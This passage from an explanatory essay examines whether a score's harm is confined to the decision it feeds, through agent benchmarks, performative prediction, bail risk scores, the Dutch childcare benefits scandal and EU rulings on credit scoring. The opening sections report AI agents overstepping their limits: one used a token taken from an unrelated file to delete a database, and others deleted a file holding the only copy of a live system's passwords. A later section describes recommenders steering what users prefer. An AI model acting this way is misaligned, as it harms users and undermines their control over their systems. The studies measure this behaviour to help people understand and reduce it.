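This is good evidence that permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do, but it doesn't show that the agent made no difference. The customer meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one. By Crane's account, nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion, and the agent took a token from an unrelated file to carry one out. A credit-scoring program could have run on the same machine, with the same token stored there, without putting the database at risk, because it only outputs scores and doesn't send requests to Railway.

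Overly broad permissions do harm only when something uses them. An agent looks for ways around obstacles, which is much of its value to a programmer, and it may find access that the agent's owner forgot they had granted. Limiting the actions it can take reduces this danger but may also make it less useful.

### How often agents make unrequested changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models with the same tools have these accidents at very different rates, which suggests that permissions alone don't explain them. The study gave 11 language models the same 201 office tasks, involving email, calendars and support tickets, with the same tools and instructions. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorised. A program then replayed every run and flagged any change outside the list, apart from minor bookkeeping, so the researchers didn't have to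 list everything an agent might damage.

Many of the tasks contained a trap. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject, so the agent should ask which one the user means. In another, the user asks for a reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent might also add an unrequested comment to the company's internal ticket.

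The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate was 8.4% on unambiguous tasks and 38.8% on ambiguous ones, even though the agents were instructed to ask when a request was unclear. In about half of the affected runs, the change was visible outside the user's organisation.

Even with identical permissions, the rate of unauthorised changes varied by model, from 5.5% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The amount of work completed doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each completed about 88% of tasks, but made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and 23.9% of runs, respectively.

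The study's headline finding is that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. This figure includes the ambiguous tasks, which had no goal to meet, so every run on them counted as a success. Without those tasks, the figure is 4.1%. The study also measures breaches of authorisation, not harm, so an extra comment on an internal ticket counts as much as a confidential email to the wrong client.

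In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on programming agents, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted it.

The results show how much the software around a model matters. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted outside the scope of the task.

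| Agent product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| **Gemini CLI** | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| **Codex CLI** | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| **OpenHands** | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The rate for Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranged from 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, to 27.7% in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues had turned off permission checks such as Claude Code's classifier, so the figures describe agents without that protection. The difference between the two products supports part of the permissions objection, since the same model caused far fewer problems in the one that stopped to ask.

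The wording of the request also mattered. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues compared prompts that stated what the agent was allowed to touch with prompts that did not. Without the statement, Sonnet 4.6's rate in Claude Code rose from 3.9% to 15.8%, and GLM-4.6's from zero to 17.1%. In the larger and more varied set, the effect for GLM-4.6 was smaller, at 2.6 percentage points.

Their method counts a run as out of scope only if the run triggers a trap that the researchers defined beforehand, so it can miss harms they did not foresee. A person who rechecked a sample of 50 runs also found that about a quarter of the flagged ones were false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

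*SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios designed to provoke this behaviour, found it in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. None of these rates measures how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the researchers chose situations where overstepping was easy. The leading AI companies have also since released newer models.

It is not yet clear how much usefulness an agent loses by asking first. In a follow-up experiment on 115 tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* found that a policy of seeking confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. In tests by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks, slightly more than any of the less cautious products. However, OpenHands's out-of-scope rates exclude runs that timed out.

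## Scores and rankings that change what they measure

The lender's table in the containment argument separates applicants who would default from those who would repay, as if this were settled before anyone calculated a score. But lenders also use scores to set interest rates, and a higher rate makes a loan harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that estimates an applicant is likely to default, charges a higher interest rate for that reason, and so makes the default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I promise", which perform an act instead of reporting one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

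Performative predictions put pressure on premise 2, that a result affects the world only through the decision it feeds.

### A score that raises the default rate

Take 10,000 similar borrowers, 5% of whom would default at the lender's ordinary interest rate. The lender adds a surcharge that grows with the predicted risk, and the surcharge pushes some people into default:

default rate = 0.05 + 0.4 × predicted risk

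The lender trains its first model on old loans without surcharges, so the model predicts a 5% default rate. The surcharge for a 5% risk then raises the rate to 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 7%. The lender retrains the model on the new loans, gets a prediction of 7%, and raises the surcharge again.

| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 5% | 7% |
| **Second** | 7% | 7.8% |
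| **Third** | 7.8% | 8.12% |
| **Fourth** | 8.12% | 8.25% |
| **Eventually** | 8.33% | 8.33% |

The prediction p settles where p = 0.05 + 0.4p, which gives p = 0.05/0.6, or 8.33%. The score is then perfectly calibrated, meaning that borrowers default exactly as often as it predicts, so comparing the final model's predictions with its results would show no error. But 833 of the 10,000 borrowers default, two thirds more than the 500 who would default if the predictions had no effect.

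The earlier worst case of $10.4 million for a lender with 10,000 applicants no longer holds if the surcharge itself can cause defaults, because that calculation fixed the number of would-be defaulters at 1,000. An applicant who would have repaid at the ordinary rate but defaults under the surcharge costs the lender $5,000 plus the $600 profit it would have made. The largest possible loss on one applicant is therefore $5,600, which raises the cruder bound from $50 million to $56 million.

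The feedback can also put borrowers in the wrong order. Suppose a second group would default 6% of the time at the ordinary rate, but has more savings, so the multiplier is 0.1 instead of 0.4. After retraining, its predicted default rate is 0.06/0.9, or 6.67%. The second group now looks safer than the first, although it was riskier before the lender charged anyone extra. Hardt (2026) works out the general case in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. The final scores stay proportional to the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model if the feedback is equally strong for everyone, but may not if its strength varies from person to person.

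### Stable and optimal models

Textbook machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once somebody puts that model to use. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

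PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ measures the model's error on that case. Changing θ changes both the model's errors and the cases on which it makes them.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. In the loan example, the model that predicts 8.33% is stable. If ℓ is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), its performative risk is about 0.076. A model that predicted no risk would lead to no surcharge and a 5% default rate, for a performative risk of 0.05. That model is optimal here even though its prediction is wrong, because its error is lower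 when fewer people default.

Low error and good outcomes happen to coincide in this example. In another, from Perdomo and colleagues, the prediction affects the bias of a coin. With suitable numbers, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the prediction is 50%. The stable model predicts 75% and is right. The optimal model predicts 83%, which raises the true figure only to 77%, but its expected error is lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, which reduces performative risk by fitting the present data better, from steering, which reduces it by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

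Repeated retraining reaches a stable model under a condition that Perdomo and colleagues prove:

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example with squared error, that factor is 0.4, so the gap between prediction and outcome shrinks from 2 points to 0.8 and then to 0.32.

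Without the condition, retraining may never settle. Suppose an event is certain to happen whenever the prediction is below one half, and certain not to happen otherwise. If the model predicts 0, the event always happens, so retraining changes the prediction to 1. The event then stops happening, retraining changes the prediction back to 0, and the cycle repeats. A traffic forecast could behave like this if every driver avoided any road it predicted would be busy.

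Strong feedback can also prevent retraining from converging. If the multiplier on the loans were 1.2, each retraining would raise the predicted risk by more than the last, until everyone defaulted. Hardt shows that with a penalty of weight δ on large predictions, retraining converges as long as the multiplier is below 1 + δ. However, the penalty makes the predictions miscalibrated. In the original example, a weight of 0.4 would hold the prediction at 5% while 7% of borrowers defaulted. Fewer borrowers would default than under the calibrated score, but a regulator who compared predictions with results would prefer the calibrated one.

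### Finding the effect in the data

The lender could work out the multiplier if it kept its old models. The first three predictions were 5%, 7% and 7.8%, and the second increase divided by the first is 0.8/2 = 0.4. Hardt proves that this works in general for linear feedback, even when retraining doesn't converge, but not if the economy or the borrowers change in the meantime. A lender with only its latest model has nothing to compare it with. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers because the data such a model produces never contradict it.

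Even a record of every prediction may not show how the predictions affected outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that when a fixed formula turns an applicant's details into a prediction, researchers generally can't use the data to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the details. They can separate the two under certain conditions, such as when the predictions contain some randomness or come in a few discrete bands. With bands, a lender can compare nearly identical borrowers who fell on either side of a boundary and therefore paid different rates.

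Economists argued for decades about whether a public forecast could come true once people reacted to it. Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the prediction, with no sudden jumps. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that even with jumps, an algorithm can efficiently find predictions that are calibrated, both overall and within many subgroups, though it may have to pick among several predictions at random.

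Perdomo also proves that such predictions can be as bad as possible when measured by average squared error. In the paper's example, an event becomes one percentage point more likely than predicted if the prediction is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. Switching at random between 50% and a slightly higher prediction is almost perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any prediction in this example can produce. Predicting either 0% or 100% reduces it to 0.01. These two predictions are equally accurate, but if the event is a default, predicting 0% leads to 1% of borrowers defaulting, while predicting 100% leads to 99% defaulting.

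### Accurate medical models that harm patients

A hospital can harm patients by acting on a prediction that was correct when it was made. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. Researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour was growing. The centre then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped giving it to the patients who benefit most.

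The table uses invented figures for 100 patients of each type and assumes that the centre used to treat everyone.

| | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without | Treated under the new policy? | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast-growing tumour** | 40% | 20% | No | 20% |
| **Slow-growing tumour** | 60% | 60% | Yes | 60% |

A common measure of a medical score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, the model appears to have improved when twenty more patients die within six months. Its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

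Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result for a simple setting. Patients fall into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital used to treat either everybody or nobody, and now treats only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a cut-off. If the outcome is survival and the treatment helps both groups, the AUC stays the same or rises under the new policy. This holds both when the hospital used to treat everybody, so the policy harms the group that loses treatment, and when it used to treat nobody, so the policy benefits the group that gains it.

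The AUC can also fall because doctors acted on a model's predictions and prevented harm. If they give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, some of the predicted heart attacks never happen. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the similar example of a score that predicts which patients are likely to return to hospital soon after discharge. Extra care keeps some of these patients at home, which makes the score look less accurate. A hospital that withdrew every model whose accuracy dropped would therefore withdraw some that were saving lives.

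Calibration is a better warning sign in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have improved anyone's treatment. Either the hospital treats each group as before, or the treatment makes no difference to the patients for whom the policy changed. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model, which would remove the warning. The harmful policy would then be performatively stable, because the new model would predict 20% survival, the hospital would keep withholding treatment, and 20% would survive.

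The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, and the proofs don't cover scores based on many features or doctors who already treat patients differently. But in simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects. They also describe a real practice with the same structure, in which doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid burdensome treatment of patients who seem unlikely to benefit. To test whether a model helps, they recommend giving it to a random selection of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

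One practical advantage of scoring systems is that they can be tested on old records, but those tests can't show what will happen once the score changes how people are treated. A score can also do harm without making an error, and the containment claim doesn't cover that harm because it is only about the effects of errors.

### How rankings change their readers

People respond to rankings, so a ranking affects more than the order of items. A video platform predicts how long each user will watch each video and puts those with the longest predicted times at the top, where people are more likely to watch them. Over time, what people watch may also change what they like.

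In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) considered a recommender whose owners judge it by how well it predicts clicks. The owners intend it to improve by learning what users want, but it could also improve by steering users, which means changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. A change in the training method can expose an incentive to steer that previously had no effect. Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy that worked in small, artificial environments but did not work well in their simulation of content recommendation.

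*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tests a penalty for shifting users' preferences, similar to the side-effect penalties used for agents. In one simulation, a recommender trained without the penalty scored 7.49 by the preferences users had at the time of each recommendation, but −0.08 by the preferences they started with. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. A platform that compared the two systems only by users' preferences at the time of each recommendation would therefore choose the one trained without the penalty.

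These results come from simulated users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test on real ones. It recruited 9,386 people in the United States who installed a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months around the 2024 presidential election, the extension either left each person's feeds alone or applied one of five alternative algorithms, assigned at random. One algorithm raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning and lowered posts that contained insults or moral outrage. Another added news from a range of credible sources.

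On average, the five algorithms reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. That reduction equals roughly two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the United States over recent decades, but it is still small. The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

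Three of the five algorithms added or replaced posts, so the average effect isn't due only to the order of posts. The algorithm that moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down only reordered the feed, and it reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations. Moving constructive posts up without moving hostile ones down had no statistically significant effect. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably made these effects smaller than they would be if a platform changed its own ranking.

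Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in a shorter experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They studied 1,256 users of X for ten days and altered their feeds for the last seven. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party. In a parallel experiment, adding such posts made people 2.48 degrees colder. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

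In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the platform's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on hostility between parties. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect in the other direction.

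Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed led some users to follow conservative activists. These users kept following the activists after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. A platform that found an unwanted effect of its ranking might therefore not be able to undo it by restoring the old ranking.

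### The same decision, many times over

A defender of the containment claim can reply that scores still have these effects only through decisions, even if the decisions are repeated. A predicted risk of default affects a borrower only when the lender charges more, and a survival estimate affects a patient only when a doctor withholds treatment. If the lender dropped the surcharge, its model would have no effect on defaults, however often the lender retrained it. On this view, feedback makes mistakes more frequent or harder to notice but does not create a new way for them to cause harm.

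This is largely right for the loans and the radiotherapy. Defaults and deaths were always possible consequences, so the owner could still have described the kind of harm beforehand. But the owner can no longer say how much harm there will be. The lender can't fill in its table until it knows the multiplier of 0.4, and it can't tell from its accuracy figures that the multiplier exists.

The reply is less convincing when people respond to a score directly. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention borrowers who change their payment patterns to suit a credit model, and a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. No lender or school decided that they should do this. With a navigation app, only the drivers decide anything, and they may jam the road the app predicted would be fastest.

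The defender could count every such reaction as part of "the decision it feeds". Premise 2 would then be true of any score, but premise 3 would be false, because nobody has a short list of everything that borrowers, drivers or readers might do in response. If the decision is only what the lender or platform chooses to do, premise 3 may be true, but premise 2 is false for most rankings and for scores that people can see or work out.

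Calling these decisions "only repeated" also understates their effect when the same people come back. The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that a given model produces the same data no matter which model came before it. The experiment on X suggests otherwise for feeds, since the effect of the chronological feed depended on whether users had previously used the algorithmic one. Each new ranking goes to readers whom earlier rankings have changed, so a platform can't estimate the total effect by adding up separate decisions.

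A ranking is still less open-ended than an agent with a shell, and the effects on attitudes in these experiments were small. Researchers could also name many of the possible effects in advance. Stray and colleagues registered ten outcomes before they looked at the results, and found statistically significant changes in three. But they could only test for changes they had thought to measure, and a platform that measures only clicks would miss those three.

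## Where a score ends and a human decision begins

Under the containment claim, a wrong score can do harm only within "the decision it feeds". Supporters of risk scores often add that a person makes this decision and can catch a bad score. Courts and welfare agencies have used risk scores for years, and researchers have studied what officials do with them.

### A score for judges

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. From 2017 to 2019, researchers tested whether a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), changes this decision. The PSA uses age and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a high risk of violent crime. A formula combines these ratings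 with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the ratings and the recommendation only for even-numbered cases. In every case the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the arrested person's job and family.

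*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations in 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge agreed with the recommendation** | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| **Judge was more lenient** | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| **Judge was harsher** | 9.4% | 7.4% |

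The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still rejected about one in four.

This independence would be reassuring if the judge were correcting the score's mistakes. That is hard to check, because nobody knows whether a person who had to post bail would have committed a crime on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way around this. They count two kinds of mistake:

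error rate = P(signature bond, new crime) + P(cash bail, but no new crime if given a signature bond)

The last term is the share of all arrested people who would commit no crime on a signature bond, minus the share who got a signature bond and committed none. Because the cases were randomised, the first share should be the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, leaving only quantities they can observe.

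In the trial's preliminary data, 22.4% of people in the group without the score got a signature bond and committed a new crime, and 52.4% got one and did not. With the score, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. Together, these differences mean the error rate was a little under two percentage points lower with the score, which could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no significant improvement either. They estimate that automatically following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary bail than leaving the decision to the judge.

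*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the trial's final results. Among people rated 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge could see the score, compared with 58% when the judge could not. But the share of all arrested people who committed a new crime was 28% with the score and 27% without it, and the trial found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

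Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail seems to have changed few people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not under bail. If so, even a perfect score could not have prevented much crime.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial in Utah with 9,855 cases, in which judges worked from paper files without a hearing. The judges were harsher than the score. Where the PSA recommended release without bail, they agreed in about 20% of cases when they couldn't see the score and 28% when they could.

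In both places, the score changed decisions only modestly. A judge who gives a score little weight limits both the harm from a bad score and the benefit of a good one. Neither trial deliberately gave judges false scores, so neither directly shows whether judges would notice a serious fault.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research on risk scores in criminal courts. They find at most modest effects on decisions and no evidence that judges rely on scores too much. In one study they cite, the score's influence declined over time. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and covers only a few scores.

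### Changing what people care about

A score can also influence a decision by making the reader think more about risk. The PSA estimates the danger of a new crime but not the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted, and a judge deciding on bail has to weigh one against the other.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether scores affect people's decisions in ways other than by changing their estimate of the risk. They recruited 2,140 members of the public online to make simulated decisions about either pretrial detention or government loans for home improvements. To isolate this effect, they compared decisions made with and without a score about people whom participants considered equally risky.

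The scores made participants' predictions more accurate, but also changed how they weighed risk when making decisions. In the pretrial task, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%.

The lender described earlier shows how this can do harm even when the score is correct. An applicant with a 25% risk of default got the loan when the lender counted the applicant's loss from a wrongful refusal as well as its own losses, but not when it counted only its own. A loan officer who sees a correct score of 25% and stops thinking about the applicant's loss will therefore refuse someone they would otherwise have accepted, and checking the score against repayment records would not reveal the problem.

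The participants were not officials, and nobody's freedom or home depended on their answers. Green and Chen argue that the results may still apply to professionals, and cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Showing those judges a risk score made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one, but the experiment could not determine whether the score changed their priorities or their estimates of risk. The size of the effect in real courtrooms and loan offices is unknown.

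### Can a person catch a wrong score?

Many governments rely on human review to make algorithms safe. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents that require or recommend such review, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. People often fail to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and when they override it, they are usually wrong.

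Green also objects that requiring human review can make matters worse. It lets an agency adopt a poor algorithm on the grounds that somebody will check the results, and then blame that person when the results are bad. Green would instead make agencies justify the algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed review works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification.

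The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, but the fault caused it to calculate some scores from incorrect data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made.

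Staff had used their own judgment alongside the faulty scores. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports but only 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had been right to worry.

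Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. When the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would be removed from home, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all reports the tool placed in this group, and 57% of those it placed there by mistake. Some of these families may have warranted a visit for other reasons, but staff did not screen out most of the false alarms.

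De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the staff could still look up the correct information in the county's records. The staff had also heard the original call and learned the job before the tool existed. It is an open question whether people who have only ever worked with the score would do as well.

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports, some with a similar score and some without. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, for instance by saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in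 which a high score changed the decision.

These studies don't refute Green's argument. The evidence from Allegheny County is the kind Green wants agencies to produce, and it concerns experienced staff who had their own sources of information. A rule that only requires a human to approve each decision doesn't guarantee that the human will have either the experience or the information.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

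In the Netherlands, the officials who acted on a risk score knew little about how it had been reached. The Dutch tax authorities, which awarded childcare benefits to parents until 2021, introduced a "risk classification model" in 2013. This was a learning algorithm that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authorities suspended the benefits of parents selected by the model and investigated them.

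The model's inputs included income and whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Applicants without citizenship got higher scores. According to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021), the authorities acknowledged that from at least March 2016 the model also gave higher scores to people on low incomes.

An official who received a case could see the score but not the information behind it, so they couldn't tell whether the model had flagged a parent because of a problem in the application or because of a foreign passport. The authorities asked parents for more evidence but often would not say what was missing or wrong.

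The authorities treated parents as fraudsters over a missing signature or a late payment of their share of the childcare costs, and demanded large repayments immediately. The consequences were ruinous for many families. Amnesty International describes debt, unemployment, evictions, mental illness and divorce. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, cites an estimate that the authorities wrongly treated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. By June 2026, the state had compensated 44,000 people, but NL Times' *20000 parents wrongly compensated victims benefits scandal sources say* (2026) reports claims from a newspaper's sources that at least 20,000 of them were not victims of the benefits scandal. Neither the estimate nor the compensation figure shows how many families the model selected.

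A large part of this harm came from the Dutch "all or nothing" approach to repayment rather than from the model. A mother who received €9,000 in benefits over a year but failed to pay €300 of her own share could owe the full €9,000. A proportionate rule might have made her repay a few hundred euros.

The authorities also gave thousands of parents an "Intent/Gross Negligence" label, which meant they assumed the parents had made mistakes on purpose. NL Times reports that parents with this label could not repay in instalments or get debt counselling.

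The model influenced which parents were investigated, and the repayment rules largely determined how much an investigation could cost them. If the authorities had kept the model but asked only for money that parents had wrongly received, a missing signature would not have left a family with an enormous debt. Foreign parents would still have faced discrimination, investigations and suspended benefits. Choosing whom to investigate by lottery, under the same repayment rules, would have ended the extra scrutiny of foreign and poorer parents, but small mistakes would still have ruined families.

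Financial pressure on the authorities made both problems worse. According to Amnesty International, they had to show that they recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of fraud detection. This gave them a reason to recover money even when an accusation was weak.

The containment claim fits this case poorly. On paper, the model informed one decision, whether to investigate an application, and its worst error was a needless investigation or a missed mistake. But that decision led to others, such as whether to suspend the benefit, how much to reclaim and whether to allow repayment in instalments. An analyst who looked only at the decision to investigate would have missed most of the damage.

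The harm was foreseeable, though. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice*, records that civil servants warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who did not know the rules. The courts offered parents little protection. A later inquiry, described in Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), criticised the highest administrative court for continuing to approve the all-or-nothing approach after its disastrous effects were known. The court had apologised to parents in 2021.

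### When a score is legally a decision

If a score and the decision based on it come from different organisations, each can say the other is responsible. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) dealt with this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated such scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

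The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent.

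The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that the bank is the one that decides because the score affects people only through the bank's decision. That argument is a legal version of premise 2 of the containment claim.

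The court considered each of Article 22's conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. SCHUFA plainly produced its scores automatically. On the effect on the applicant, the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low.

The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The applicant could not use that right against SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank might owe an explanation but couldn't give one, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

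The legal status of a score therefore depends on how other people use it. If two agencies ran identical formulas but only one had clients who nearly always followed its scores, only that agency would be making decisions. This is awkward for an agency that can't control its clients, but it is a realistic way to judge how separate a score is from a decision. By the same measure, the PSA in Dane County was much less of a decision than SCHUFA's score, because the judge rejected about a quarter of its recommendations.

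Under the judgment, an agency whose scores count as decisions can keep scoring people only if it relies on one of the three exceptions. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let people ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and challenge the result. The German court doubted whether Germany's law on scoring qualified as an exception, partly because that law covers the use of a score but not its calculation.

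In February 2025, the same EU court ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

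### One score, many lenders

An applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses can usually try another. But if every bank uses the same faulty score, they will all refuse the applicant. A bank may not notice this problem, even if it carefully limits the harm of its own refusals.

Suppose 10,000 people who would all repay a loan apply to each of five banks. The table compares banks that use separate scores, whose errors are independent, with banks that share one score and apply the same cut-off.

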